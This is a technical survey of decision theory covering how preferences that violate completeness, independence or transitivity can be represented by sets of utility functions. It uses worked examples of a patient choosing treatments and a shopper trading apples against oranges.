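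### Theorems that recover the whole preference

Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, studied how a coalition's preferences depend on those of its members, and allowed both to be incomplete. Their representation theorem dates from 1998. As McCarthy and colleagues describe it, the theorem covers preferences on any mixture space, a slightly narrower notion than Herstein and Milnor's mixture set. The preference must satisfy independence and Herstein and Milnor's continuity condition, and its cone must be "proper", meaning that it has an interior relative to the directions it spans. Every cone is proper when there are finitely many outcomes, so in that case independence and continuity are enough.

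With infinitely many outcomes, properness is a real restriction, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok objected that no obvious axiom about preferences would justify it. McCarthy and colleagues later found one. Properness holds exactly when there is one improvement, from y to x, that can make up for the loss of any other. That is, whenever s is at least as good as t, some mixture of x and t is at least as good as the mixture of y and s with the same weights. For the patient, the improvement from w to b does this. For instance, an even chance of b or w is at least as good as an even chance of w or m₂.

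Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok published the best-known theorem in 2004, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*. They allow the outcomes to form any compact metric space, such as all sums of money from £0 to £1,000. A preference over lotteries on such a space has an expected multi-utility representation with continuous utility functions exactly when it is reflexive, transitive and continuous and satisfies independence. For continuity, two lotteries count as close when their expected values are similar under every continuous utility function, so £500 for certain is close to £501 for certain.

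The representing set is also unique once it is enlarged to include all positive multiples of its functions, with any constants added, and all averages and limits of the results. Two sets represent the same preference exactly when their enlarged sets are the same. For example, the patient's four corner functions represent the same preference as the whole four-sided region, because every point in the region is an average of the corners. The preferences therefore determine the full set of utility functions consistent with them.

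Some functions in such a set may fail Aumann's first condition. The patient strictly prefers m₁ to B(0.3) because every permitted utility puts m₁ at 0.3 or higher, and some put it above 0.3. The function with u(m₁) = 0.3 gives both the same expected utility, so an analyst who maximised that function alone might choose B(0.3) when m₁ was available. Evren proves that a compact representing set must contain a function that fails to respect some strict preference, unless the preference is complete or contains no strict preferences.

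Evren instead starts from strict preference and calls p better than q when p has strictly higher expected utility under every function in a compact set. A lottery that maximises expected utility for any one of these functions is then unbeaten, meaning that no available lottery is better. If the set of functions is also convex, every unbeaten lottery in a convex set of lotteries maximises expected utility for one of the functions. The drawback is that a tie under a single function prevents p from being better than q, even if p has higher expected utility under all the others.

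The choice between these approaches depends on continuity. At a success rate of exactly 30 per cent, the patient strictly prefers m₁ to the operation, but at any slightly higher rate the two become unranked. An agent with complete preferences would be indifferent at the rate where her preference changes. Anyone who wants strict preferences to hold after every sufficiently small change in the lotteries must therefore give up either completeness or the continuity axiom. David Schmeidler proved a general version of this result in 1971.

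Karni and Galaabaatar (2012), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, also begin with strict preference. They describe their approach as "constructive", in contrast to earlier proofs from convex analysis, which includes the separation argument for cones. According to Evren, their theorem applies to finite-dimensional sets of lotteries that contain a best and a worst lottery. They derive a closed weak preference from an open strict one. They avoid Schmeidler's conflict because, in their model, one lottery can be at least as good as another, but not the reverse, without being strictly preferred to it. This leaves open which of the two relations should guide the agent's choices.

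The cone method also works when the agent does not know the probabilities. In Nau's model, an act gives a lottery in each possible state of the world. Independence again produces a cone, whose dual is a convex set of functions v(s, c) that assign a value to each outcome c in each state s. If beliefs and tastes are separate, v(s, c) is the probability of s times the utility of c. The average of two such products is usually not a product, so the set of probability and utility pairs need not be convex. The usual axiom that tastes do not depend on the state guarantees only that at least one function in the set is such a product. Nau had to strengthen the axiom to obtain a representation that uses only such products.

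### Infinitely many outcomes

Any of the usual continuity conditions makes the cone closed when there are finitely many outcomes, but with infinitely many, some of them are too weak to guarantee the closedness that the bipolar theorem requires.

The theorem of Dubra and colleagues depends on their assumption that the outcome space is compact. Evren showed in 2008 that the theorem fails for some larger outcome spaces unless the utility functions may be discontinuous, according to *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015).

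McCarthy and colleagues prove that Herstein and Milnor's continuity condition, together with independence, guarantees a representation by linear functions when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, meaning that a list of directions, possibly infinite, is enough to generate all the others. On every mixture space of uncountable dimension, some preference satisfies both conditions but has no such representation. The set of all lotteries over an infinite compact space has uncountable dimension, so Dubra and colleagues could not have replaced their continuity axiom with this one. It is not known whether their theorem would hold under a condition of intermediate strength, which requires that, for each lottery, the set of lotteries at least as good as it and the set of lotteries it is at least as good as both be closed.

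McCarthy and colleagues also found a sufficient condition that works in many spaces of uncountable dimension. Properness requires one improvement that can make up for the loss of any other. Their condition allows a countable collection of improvements instead, as long as each loss has one in the collection that can make up for it. Suppose a policy can change the lives of only finitely many people in an endless line, and one policy is at least as good as another only if nobody is worse off under it. No single improvement can make up for every loss, because each improvement leaves somebody out. But there are only countably many finite groups of people, so one improvement for each group is enough. The condition is not necessary for a representation. It fails if there are uncountably many people, but the preference can still be represented with one function for each person.

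Dubra and colleagues had asked whether their theorem also holds for simple lotteries on an arbitrary set of outcomes. A simple lottery gives positive probability to only finitely many outcomes. Leonetti answers that the theorem holds when the set is countable, but that on every uncountable set some preference satisfies the axioms and has no expected multi-utility representation. His continuity axiom concerns sequences of lotteries, and a sequence of simple lotteries involves at most countably many outcomes. A cone with uncountably many dimensions can therefore meet a condition on sequences without being closed.

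This does not contradict the 2004 theorem, because Leonetti counts fewer sequences as convergent. A sequence of lotteries converges only if the expected value of every utility function, continuous or not, approaches its value under the limiting lottery. Sure payments of £501, £500.50, £500.25 and so on therefore do not converge to a sure £500. With fewer convergent sequences, the axiom rules out fewer preferences. If only the expected values of bounded utility functions have to converge, the theorem gives a representation by bounded functions for a countable set of outcomes.

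These failures occur only in very large spaces of lotteries. They do not affect a patient with four outcomes or any questionnaire with a finite set of possible results.

### Dropping transitivity as well

Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) dropped completeness, transitivity and continuity together, keeping only reflexivity and independence. They found that a representation still exists, but it uses a collection of sets of utility functions, called coalitions, instead of one set. The agent finds p at least as good as q exactly when every coalition contains at least one function u with E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u].

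Adding back the other axioms simplifies the collection. The table shows some of their results for a compact space of outcomes, all of which assume independence, reflexivity and continuity.

| Further axioms | When p is at least as good as q |
|---|---|
| None | Every coalition has a function that gives p at least as much |
| Completeness | The same, and any two coalitions share a function |
| Completeness, with strict preference transitive | At least one function in a single set gives p at least as much |
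| Transitivity | Every function in a single set gives p at least as much |
| Completeness and transitivity | The only function gives p at least as much |

Under the third row, a preference can be complete but intransitive. Suppose prizes range from 0 to 1, and the set contains t, t² and all their averages. A certain 0.5 is at least as good as an even chance of 0 or 1, because the two have the same expected value under t. The even chance is at least as good as a certain 0.6, because its expected value under t² is 0.5, while that of a certain 0.6 is 0.36. Yet a certain 0.6 is strictly better than a certain 0.5.

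Hara and colleagues use the representation to explain preference reversals, in which a person prefers a likely small prize to an unlikely large one but sets a higher minimum selling price for the unlikely one. They construct an agent who does this while satisfying independence, continuity and completeness, and whose strict preferences contain no cycles. The reversal is impossible if strict preference is transitive. An observer who inferred her preferences from her selling prices would get some of them wrong.

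For finitely many outcomes, a short argument shows why independence is enough. The proof that only directions matter did not use completeness, transitivity or continuity, so the agent still has a set of preferred directions, though it may be neither convex nor closed. For each direction d outside this set, form the coalition of all utility functions that are negative on d. This coalition blocks d. It blocks no preferred direction, because for any direction that does not point exactly the same way as d, some function in the coalition is at least zero on that direction. If no directions are missing, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, and a single constant function represents her. The argument requires each direction to be preferred everywhere or nowhere, and without independence the same change in probabilities could be an improvement at one lottery but not at another.

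## What breaks when independence fails as well as completeness

The same change in probabilities can appeal to a person in one situation and not in another, for ordinary reasons. Suppose a patient prefers a drug that always brings a partial recovery to an operation with an 80 per cent chance of a full recovery, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. Her doctor then finds a 75 per cent chance that neither treatment will have any effect on her. The drug now offers a 25 per cent chance of a partial recovery, and the operation a 20 per cent chance of a full one. She will probably get nothing either way, so she switches to the operation. But each new lottery mixes the old one with the same 75 per cent chance of no improvement, so independence requires her to keep preferring the drug.

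Economists call this pattern the Allais paradox, after Maurice Allais, who rejected the independence axiom in 1953. A patient who feels this way about certainty may also be unable to rank a partial recovery against an operation with even odds, so one person can easily violate both independence and completeness. But theorists have mostly treated weakening completeness and giving up independence as alternatives. An editor's note on Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 article *Decision Theory without "Independence" or without "Ordering"* named them as two main lines of revision. Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin (2017), in *Incomplete Variational Preferences*, listed only five studies that did both. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) drops completeness but keeps a strong form of independence, because its multi-utility theorem depends on it.

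Chambers and colleagues also doubt that the usual defences of independence work once preferences are incomplete. In these defences, a person judges a lottery by splitting it into stages and ranking the parts. Take the lottery that gives b with probability 0.4, w with probability 0.1 and m otherwise. It can be split into a fair coin toss between the 80 per cent operation and the drug, or into a 10 per cent chance of w and a 90 per cent chance of some lottery over m and b, or in endless other ways. To use every split, the patient would have to rank every possible option, not just the ones open to her. Incompleteness is less of a problem for transitivity, because an agent who can leave difficult pairs unranked runs less risk that a chain of comparisons will commit her to a ranking she rejects.

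This weakens a defence of independence but doesn't show that the axiom is wrong. A patient who ranks the drug above the operation can still reason that only one side of the coin will come up. Other defences rely on exchanging equally good options. Seidenfeld offered a proof that a person can replace an option at a later choice with one that is exactly as good. *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (Rabinowicz 2000) continues a dispute over whether the proof is valid. Seidenfeld had already replied in that dispute that the proof covers only agents whose preferences stay stable throughout. An agent with incomplete preferences may in any case have few equally good options to exchange.

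### Independence and Negative Dominance

Incompleteness can be a reason to give up independence, even for someone with no special preference for certainty. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows this using the example of a consumer who trades apples against oranges.

Suppose a shopper always wants more apples and more oranges, but has no settled exchange rate between them. Write (x, y) for a gain of x apples and y oranges. In particular, she does not rank either (3, 0) or (0, 3) against (1, 1). She is offered a choice between (1, 1) for certain and a lottery with an even chance of (3, 0) or (0, 3). The lottery gives her 1.5 apples and 1.5 oranges on average, which is more of each fruit than (1, 1). Yet she does not prefer either of its possible prizes to (1, 1).

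Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance rules out a preference for the lottery. Under this principle, an agent who strictly prefers a lottery f to a lottery g must strictly prefer some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g. When preferences are complete, this reduces to a principle that every plausible theory satisfies, namely that if every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f, then g is at least as good as f. Lederman thinks Negative Dominance is no less plausible when preferences are incomplete.

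The obvious suspect is the use of averages. An even chance of (3, 3) or (0, 0) has the same average as the stallholder's lottery, but a very different structure, because the shopper gets many apples exactly when she gets many oranges. She could sensibly prefer that lottery to (1, 1) without preferring the stallholder's. But a much weaker assumption about averages causes the same trouble when combined with independence. Lederman calls it Unidimensional Expectations. It covers only lotteries whose prizes differ in just one fruit, and makes each of them exactly as good as its average. A shopper who is neutral about risk and values each extra apple or orange equally will satisfy it. With the numbers adapted to this example, the argument runs as follows:

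1. An even chance of (−1, 1) or (3, 1) is exactly as good as (1, 1), because the prizes differ only in apples and average one apple. An even chance of (1, −1) or (1, 3) is exactly as good as (1, 1) for the same reason.
2. By independence, an equal chance of all four bundles is also exactly as good as (1, 1).
3. Replace (−1, 1) with (−1, 3), and (1, −1) with (3, −1). Both changes add fruit and take none away, so by independence the new lottery is better than (1, 1).
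4. The new lottery gives equal chances of (−1, 3), (1, 3), (3, −1) and (3, 1). The bundles with three oranges average (0, 3), and the bundles with three apples average (3, 0).
5. By independence, the new lottery is exactly as good as an even chance of (0, 3) or (3, 0). That even chance is therefore better than (1, 1), which contradicts Negative Dominance.

The argument requires the shopper to leave (3, 0) and (0, 3) unranked against (1, 1), but she may still gladly make other trades between the fruits, such as giving up one orange for a hundred apples.

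A principle similar to Negative Dominance fails, so a critic might suspect Negative Dominance instead. Manzini and Mariotti proposed in 2008 that if f₁ is unranked against g₁, and f₂ against g₂, then any mixture of f₁ and f₂ is unranked against the mixture of g₁ and g₂ with the same probabilities. Suppose the shopper ranks neither (4, 0) against (0, 3) nor (0, 4) against (3, 0). Their principle then leaves an even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4) unranked against an even chance of (0, 3) or (3, 0), although the first lottery adds a piece of fruit to each prize of the second. Negative Dominance does not imply this, because it applies only when the agent prefers no prize of one lottery to any prize of the other, and here she prefers (4, 0) to (3, 0).

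### Replies to the conflict

Those who keep independence can point out that the stallholder's lottery is worth more than (1, 1) at every possible exchange rate. If an apple is worth a and an orange is worth c, both positive, the lottery is worth 1.5(a + c) on average, while (1, 1) is worth only a + c. The shopper has not settled which prize is better, but the better one always beats (1, 1). It is (3, 0) if apples are worth at least as much as oranges, and (0, 3) otherwise.

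Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, develops this into an explanation of why Negative Dominance might fail. Perhaps one bundle is always at least as good for her as the other, but it is indeterminate which. The lottery could then be determinately better than (1, 1) even though neither prize is. This explanation works well if each utility function in the set is a candidate for the truth about what is good for her. It does not help people who think there is no such truth and that neither bundle is at least as good as the other. They would have to say that she should prefer the lottery because of its overall structure rather than because of anything she might win. Lederman finds that hard to accept without further explanation.

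Independence and Negative Dominance are compatible if the shopper gives up Unidimensional Expectations. Lederman shows this with the set of all utility functions that never fall when the quantity of a fruit rises. One function in the set gives 1 to any bundle with at least one apple and one orange, and 0 to the rest, so (1, 1) scores higher than the stallholder's lottery. Another gives 0 to any bundle with at most one apple and at most one orange, and 1 to the rest, so the lottery scores higher. The shopper therefore does not rank the two, as Negative Dominance requires. But the shopper also no longer ranks one apple for certain against an even chance of no apples or two. Allowing for risk aversion does not help, because Lederman proves that the conflict remains when Unidimensional Expectations is replaced with two weaker conditions. The first is that every lottery that varies in only one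 fruit is exactly as good as some sure amount between its best and worst prizes. The second is that every intermediate amount is exactly as good as some lottery between more and less. To keep both Independence and Negative Dominance, the shopper has to give up some of these equivalences even when only the number of apples varies.

Another way out is to keep completeness. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) derive a similar conflict between a weak form of Negative Dominance and a weak principle about groups, on which a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. They use the conflict to argue against incomparable values. Lederman, writing alone, considers puzzles like the shopper's only modest evidence that preferences must be complete. Which outcomes are better and which lotteries are better may be separate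 questions, and puzzling results about lotteries need not cast doubt on the claim that some outcomes are incomparable.

Lederman proves that the shopper's ranking of sure bundles is jointly consistent with three principles that could replace independence. The first is Negative Dominance. Under the second, a lottery is exactly as good as its average whenever she ranks all its prizes against one another. Under the third, a lottery gets better when some of its prizes improve and none get worse. Under these principles, she prefers an even chance of (3, 3) or (0, 0) to (1, 1), and can leave the stallholder's lottery unranked. In the theory Lederman builds to prove this, independence fails at steps 2 and 5 of the argument.

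Nobody has explained why independence should fail in the shopper's case, so Lederman does not endorse the theory. The Allais paradox doesn't supply an explanation. People usually explain the Allais choices by saying that mixing changes how safe a lottery is, but the shopper is neutral about risk. Defenders of those choices also claim only that a rational person may make them, whereas here every rational person with the shopper's gaps would have to violate independence. Someone can therefore accept either case against the axiom without accepting the other.

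Lederman also looked for a simple formula for a utility function, or a set of utility functions, that would represent the new theory, but did not find one. Some representing set must exist, because the relation is a preorder. Building it is much harder when completeness and independence both fail than when only one does.

### Complete preferences without independence

Return to the outcomes w, m and b, and write p_m and p_b for the probabilities that a lottery p gives to m and b. Suppose that a patient with complete preferences ranks lotteries by this function:

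V₁(p) = (0.75p_m + p_b)/(1 + 0.5p_m)

V₁ is an example of weighted utility, an average in which some outcomes count for more than their probabilities. Here m has a utility of 0.5 but one and a half times the weight of w or b. A benchmark lottery B(α) contains no m, so V₁ gives it the value α. Under V₁, getting m for certain has the value 0.75/1.5, or 0.5, so m is exactly as good as B(0.5).

The extra weight pulls the value of any lottery containing m towards 0.5. Under independence, the even mixture of m and w would be as good as B(0.25), but V₁ gives it 0.375/1.25, or 0.3. The mixture 0.2m + 0.8b would be as good as B(0.9), but V₁ gives it 0.95/1.1, or about 0.864. For this patient, a partial recovery counts for more when the other possible outcome is no improvement. The patient in the Allais example has the opposite tendency.

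An analyst can still calibrate every lottery, but now has to assume that a higher success rate is always better and that no lottery ranks above b or below w, because the earlier proofs of both used independence. The rest of the argument then works for any lottery p as it did for a single outcome, and gives a success rate at which the operation is as good as p. That rate is the value of p, and by transitivity p is at least as good as q exactly when p's value is at least as high as q's.

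A single function therefore represents the preference, but it assigns values to lotteries, not just to outcomes. The analyst can no longer infer anything about the even mixture of m and w from the fact that m is exactly as good as B(0.5), and must calibrate that mixture separately. If probabilities are restricted to multiples of 0.1, the triangle contains 66 lotteries. Eleven of them are benchmark lotteries, which leaves 55 to calibrate, compared with one under independence. With probabilities in whole percentage points, there are 5,050 to calibrate.

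This is a lot of work, but each calibration places a lottery on the same scale as all the others, so the 55 calibrations are enough to rank all 2,145 pairs among the 66 lotteries. Chambers and colleagues make the same point about gambles for money. If preferences are complete, assigning each gamble the sure sum that is exactly as good gives a function that represents them, with or without independence. If preferences are incomplete, the smallest sure sum that is at least as good as the gamble can be larger than the largest sure sum that the gamble is at least as good as. The sums in between are unranked against the gamble, so no single sum can represent it.

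### The two-criterion agent

Now give the patient a second criterion:

V₂(p) = 0.4p_m + p_b

This is an ordinary expected utility, with m at 0.4. The two-criterion agent finds p at least as good as q exactly when V₁(p) ≥ V₁(q) and V₂(p) ≥ V₂(q). The agent could be a couple choosing a treatment together, where each partner uses one of the criteria and they rank two treatments only when they agree. The agent's preference is reflexive, transitive and continuous, but it violates completeness and independence.

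Both criteria give B(α) the value α. They give m the values 0.5 and 0.4, so m is better than B(0.4), B(0.5) is better than m, and m is unranked against B(α) for every α between 0.4 and 0.5. The analyst has no benchmark lottery to substitute for m, as with the earlier patient who violated only completeness. That patient's answers still determined a cone of preferred directions. Suppose the analyst applies the same method here, infers from the agent's answers about m that u(m) lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and uses these limits to predict a range of expected utilities for any other lottery.

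| Lottery | V₁ | V₂ | Range predicted from m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5m + 0.5w | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 to 0.250 |
| m | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 to 0.500 |
| 0.5m + 0.5b | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 to 0.750 |
| 0.2m + 0.8b | 0.864 | 0.880 | 0.880 to 0.900 |

The predictions go wrong in three different ways:

- The method finds a ranking where the agent has none. B(0.5) is better than m, so mixing both equally with w should make B(0.25) better than 0.5m + 0.5w. In fact the two are unranked, because V₁ gives 0.25 against 0.3 and V₂ gives 0.25 against 0.2.
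- It reverses a ranking. Since m is better than B(0.4), mixing each with b, with weight 0.8 on b, should make 0.2m + 0.8b better than B(0.88). In fact B(0.88) is better, because V₁ gives it 0.88 against 0.864, while V₂ gives both lotteries 0.88.
- It leaves a pair unranked that the agent ranks. The predicted range for 0.5m + 0.5b includes 0.72, so the mixture should be unranked against B(0.72). In fact B(0.72) is better, because both criteria give the mixture exactly 0.7.

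In the triangle, lotteries with the same V₂ value lie on parallel lines with slope 2/3. Lotteries with the same V₁ value lie on straight lines that fan out from a point beyond the sloping side, with slope 3 at w, 1 at m and 1/3 at b. The upper contour set of a lottery consists of everything on or above both of the lines through it. At m, the boundary runs along the line with slope 1, so a step up and to the right with that slope stays in the upper contour set. At 0.5m + 0.5w, the V₁ line has slope 3/2, so the same step leaves the upper contour set, and no single cone can describe these sets at every lottery.

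The two families share one line, which runs from B(0.7) to 0.5m + 0.5b. Every lottery on it has the value 0.7 under both criteria, so the agent is indifferent between them. But even with this exact indifference, the analyst cannot substitute one of these lotteries for another inside a mixture. An equal mixture of 0.5m + 0.5b and w has the value 0.389 under V₁ and 0.35 under V₂, while an equal mixture of B(0.7) and w is B(0.35), which is worse.

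More questions may not reveal the mistake. V₂ is an expected utility and agrees with every comparison the agent makes, so a list of true comparisons never becomes contradictory. Suppose the analyst learns that B(0.88) is at least as good as 0.2m + 0.8b. This implies 0.2u(m) + 0.8 ≤ 0.88, so u(m) is at most 0.4. The earlier comparisons already require u(m) to be at least 0.4, so the analyst would conclude that u(m) is exactly 0.4, that the agent's preferences are complete, and that B(0.45) is better than m. The analyst can discover the error only by also having recorded that the agent declined to rank B(0.45) against m.

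### What follows from a finite list of comparisons

A more careful analyst might drop independence and use only the axioms that the agent satisfies. The analyst can then infer new comparisons from the recorded ones only by reflexivity, transitivity and continuity, which yield very little.

To prove this, take any finite list of the agent's comparisons, each stating that one lottery is at least as good as another. Define a new relation R, in which p R q if p and q are the same lottery, or if a chain of listed comparisons leads from p to q. R has all three properties:

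- It is reflexive, since every lottery is the same as itself.
- It is transitive, since joining a chain from p to q with a chain from q to r gives a chain from p to r.
- It is continuous. Suppose that pₙ R qₙ for every n, that pₙ approaches p and that qₙ approaches q. The list is finite, so R relates only finitely many pairs of different lotteries. Either pₙ and qₙ are the same lottery infinitely often, and then p and q are the same, or one pair of different lotteries recurs infinitely often, and then p and q are that pair. In both cases p R q.

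R therefore satisfies these axioms and contains every comparison on the list, so anything that the list and the axioms together imply must hold in R. If a lottery r does not appear on the list, no chain starts or ends at r, and R does not rank it against any other lottery. The list therefore implies nothing about how r compares with other lotteries.

Recording the agent's refusals does not change this. The agent makes every comparison in R, because her preference is transitive. So if she denies that p is at least as good as q, R does not relate p to q.

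Suppose the two-criterion agent's list includes two comparisons, that B(0.5) is at least as good as m and that m is at least as good as B(0.4). The only new comparison that follows is that B(0.5) is at least as good as B(0.4). Under independence, the original two comparisons would set limits on the value of every lottery in the triangle.

An analyst could reasonably add a dominance axiom, which states that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one never makes a lottery worse. In the triangle, p then ranks at least as high as q whenever p gives at least as much probability to b as q does and no more to w. Chains can now include dominance steps. For example, 0.9m + 0.1b is at least as good as m, m is at least as good as B(0.4), and B(0.4) is at least as good as B(0.35), so 0.9m + 0.1b is at least as good as B(0.35). The extended relation is still continuous, because a chain needs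 only finitely many listed comparisons and dominance holds in the limit. But a listed comparison now helps only with lotteries that dominate its better side or that its worse side dominates. The two answers about m still do not settle whether 0.5m + 0.5w is at least as good as B(0.2), though independence would.

Chambers and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about gambles for money. They imagine a subject who holds an asset that pays 1 in each of two states of the world, or (1, 1). Two other assets pay (0, 2) and (2, 0). The subject's answers imply that three payoff pairs are at least as good as the asset she holds: (0.5, 2.5), (2, 0) and (1, 1) itself. On the most cautious reconstruction of her preferences, another asset is at least as good as hers only if it pays at least as much in both states as one of these three. The asset (1.5, 0.5) does not qualify, even though it is halfway between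 (1, 1) and (2, 0). They note that this kind of reconstruction works for any data of the same form and always satisfies the basic axioms, which here include the axiom that more money is better. Strictly speaking, then, no such experiment could refute those axioms.

Even if the analyst calibrates each lottery from both sides, some pairs still need direct comparison. For each lottery p, the analyst could find the highest success rate at which p is at least as good as the operation, and the lowest at which the operation is at least as good as p. If p's range lies entirely above q's, p is better than q by transitivity. If the ranges overlap, the analyst has to ask about the pair.

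A patient may not rank two options even when both ends of one range are at least as high as those of the other. The earlier patient, who violated only completeness, did not rank the injections and the new drug, although their ranges were ordered this way. We could tell this from her cone without asking her another question. Without independence there is no such cone, so the number of questions can grow with the number of pairs. With probabilities in whole percentage points, there are 5,151 lotteries over three outcomes and more than 13 million pairs, although dominance determines the ranking of some pairs.

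The discussion so far covers only what follows from the agent's answers alone. An analyst who had some reason to think that the agent's criteria took the form of V₁, with an unknown utility and an unknown weight for m, could learn a great deal from a few questions. But this would be a substantial assumption about how the agent ranks lotteries that nobody has asked her about, and it would replace independence as the basis for inferring those rankings from her answers.

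### What each case requires

Vladimir Levin proved that continuous representing functions exist even when both axioms fail. However, a finite set of answers does not determine them. The table shows what an analyst has to build for continuous preferences over lotteries with n outcomes, and the answers needed to build it.

| | Independence holds | Independence fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | One utility function on outcomes. Calibrating n − 2 outcomes is enough. | One function on lotteries. Every lottery needs its own calibration, except the benchmark lotteries. |
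| **Incomplete** | A set of utility functions on outcomes. The analyst needs enough comparisons to generate the cone, and a finite list is sometimes enough. | A set of functions on lotteries. Every pair needs its own comparison, unless transitivity or dominance settles it. |

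## Representations that exist but are not constructed, 2002 to 2025

The two functions V₁ and V₂ represent the two-criterion agent's preference because they define it. Every other preorder also has a representing set of functions, even if nobody knows a formula for it. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, developed the general theory of these representations and called its requirements "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions has to be finite. The theory does not require independence or that the options be lotteries.

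### One function for each lottery

For each lottery z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x is at least as good as z, and 0 otherwise. These functions together represent the preference.

Suppose first that p is at least as good as q, and take any z. If u_z(q) = 1, then q is at least as good as z. By transitivity, p is also at least as good as z, so u_z(p) = 1. If u_z(q) = 0, then u_z(p) cannot be lower. Therefore u_z(p) ≥ u_z(q) for every z.

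Now suppose every function assigns p at least as high a value as it assigns q. One of these functions is u_q. By reflexivity u_q(q) = 1, so u_q(p) = 1, which means p is at least as good as q.

For example, the two-criterion agent does not rank m against B(0.45). The function for m gives 1 to m and 0 to B(0.45), and the function for B(0.45) swaps these values, so the two functions rank the pair in opposite orders.

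The proof uses only transitivity, in the first half, and reflexivity, in the second. But it does not give the analyst a way to construct the functions without already knowing the preference. To write down u_z, she needs the whole upper contour set of z, because u_z(x) only records whether the agent finds x at least as good as z. For the 5,151 lotteries with probabilities in whole percentage points, the functions form a table with 5,151 rows and 5,151 columns, and filling it in requires asking the agent about every pair. Under independence, by contrast, a utility of 0.4 for m lets her predict answers to questions that nobody has asked.

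### Continuous functions

The function u_z jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of an upper contour set, so it can assign 0 to one lottery and 1 to another with almost the same probabilities. In *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, Ok (2002) found continuous representations by a list of functions for preferences that are "not too incomplete". A theorem of Vladimir Levin covers many more preferences. In the version given in *On continuous multi-utility representations of semi-closed and closed preorders* (Bosi and Herden, 2015), every closed preorder on a locally compact, σ-compact Hausdorff space has a continuous multi-utility representation.

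A preorder is closed if it satisfies the continuity axiom as stated for the patient, where the probabilities in both lotteries may move towards a limit. The other conditions concern the space of options. A space is Hausdorff if any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, locally compact if every point has a compact neighbourhood, and σ-compact if countably many compact sets cover it. Lotteries over finitely many outcomes fill a triangle, a pyramid or a similar figure in more dimensions. This figure is closed and bounded, and therefore compact, so it meets all these conditions, and a closed preference over these lotteries is enough for a representation to exist.

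*Time functions as utilities* (2009) notes that Levin's paper did not explicitly state the part about a whole set of functions. It concerned the existence of one continuous function that respects strict preferences. Minguzzi (2011), in *Topological conditions for the representation of preorders by continuous utilities*, derives the set from a separation argument, which for lotteries goes as follows:

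1. Suppose that p is not at least as good as q. The representation needs a continuous function that gives p less than q but never gives a better lottery a lower value.
2. Let A contain every lottery that p is at least as good as, and let B contain every lottery at least as good as q. Both sets are closed. They have no member in common, because if r belonged to both, p would be at least as good as r and r at least as good as q, so p would be at least as good as q by transitivity.
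3. Because the space is compact and the preorder is closed, an open set around A and an open set around B can be chosen that do not overlap. The first contains every lottery that any of its members is at least as good as, and the second contains every lottery at least as good as any of its members.
4. Repeating this step between the sets already found gives a nested family of sets, labelled 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, and so on. Let f(r) be the lower limit of the labels whose sets contain r, or 1 if no set contains it. Then f is continuous, equals 0 on A and 1 on B, and never falls when a lottery improves.

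Since p is in A and q is in B, f(p) = 0 and f(q) = 1. Taking one such function for each such pair gives the representation. Here too, the analyst has to know A and B before she can construct the functions.

Bosi and Herden show that closedness is also necessary. Suppose an agent finds B(0.8 + 0.1/n) at least as good as B(0.2 + 0.1/n) for every positive integer n, but ranks no other pair of different lotteries. Every upper contour set then has at most two members and is closed, so continuity holds when one of the two lotteries being compared stays fixed. But the agent does not rank B(0.8) against B(0.2), the limits of the two sequences. Any continuous function that respects the listed comparisons assigns B(0.8) a value at least as high as B(0.2), so no set of such functions can leave this pair unranked.

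Bosi and Herden recall that this cannot happen when independence holds and there are finitely many outcomes, because continuity with one lottery fixed then implies closedness. An analyst who drops independence has to assume closedness separately.

Levin's conditions on the space are hard to relax. Bosi and Herden prove that if every closed preorder on a connected metrizable space has a continuous multi-utility representation, then the space is locally compact and has a countable base of open sets. Lotteries over unlimited sums of money do not form a locally compact space under the usual notion of convergence, because a sequence of lotteries can put the same small probability on ever larger sums without approaching any limit. Some closed preferences over these lotteries therefore have no continuous multi-utility representation, although the functions u_z still represent them.

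### What the functions leave open

In an expected multi-utility representation, the utilities of the n outcomes determine each function's value at every lottery. Levin's theorem does not provide utilities for outcomes, so a function's value at m constrains its value at 0.5m + 0.5w only as the agent's comparison of those two lotteries requires.

The functions are not unique in any useful way either. Under independence, the preference determines the representing set of Dubra and colleagues once the set includes all rescalings, averages and limits. Without independence, the cubes of V₁ and V₂ also represent the two-criterion agent's preference, as do V₁, V₂ and their product together. Differences between a function's values therefore mean nothing. The preference does determine the set of all functions that never give a better lottery a lower value, but this set contains every u_z, so describing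 it requires all the comparisons again.

Levin's theorem does not help to choose between preferences that fit the same recorded comparisons. The relation R, built earlier from chains of those comparisons, is a closed preorder, so it has a continuous representation. The agent's full preference has one too. Both representations agree with every recorded comparison, but they disagree about almost every other pair that the agent ranks.

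### The number of functions

Two functions are enough under independence for a patient who ranks m between w and b, but without independence no fixed number is enough, even with three outcomes. Suppose a patient compares three old drugs, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with three new ones, b₁, b₂ and b₃. She prefers each new drug to the two old drugs with a different number, but does not rank it against the old drug with the same number. She ranks no other pair.

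Because b₁ is not at least as good as a₁, some function must give a₁ a higher value than b₁. The same holds for the other two numbers. No function can do this for two numbers at once. If u(a₁) > u(b₁) and u(a₂) > u(b₂), then:

u(b₂) ≥ u(a₁) > u(b₁) ≥ u(a₂) > u(b₂)

This is impossible, so the patient needs at least three functions. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, gives three that work for this pattern:

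| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Second function | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Third function | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

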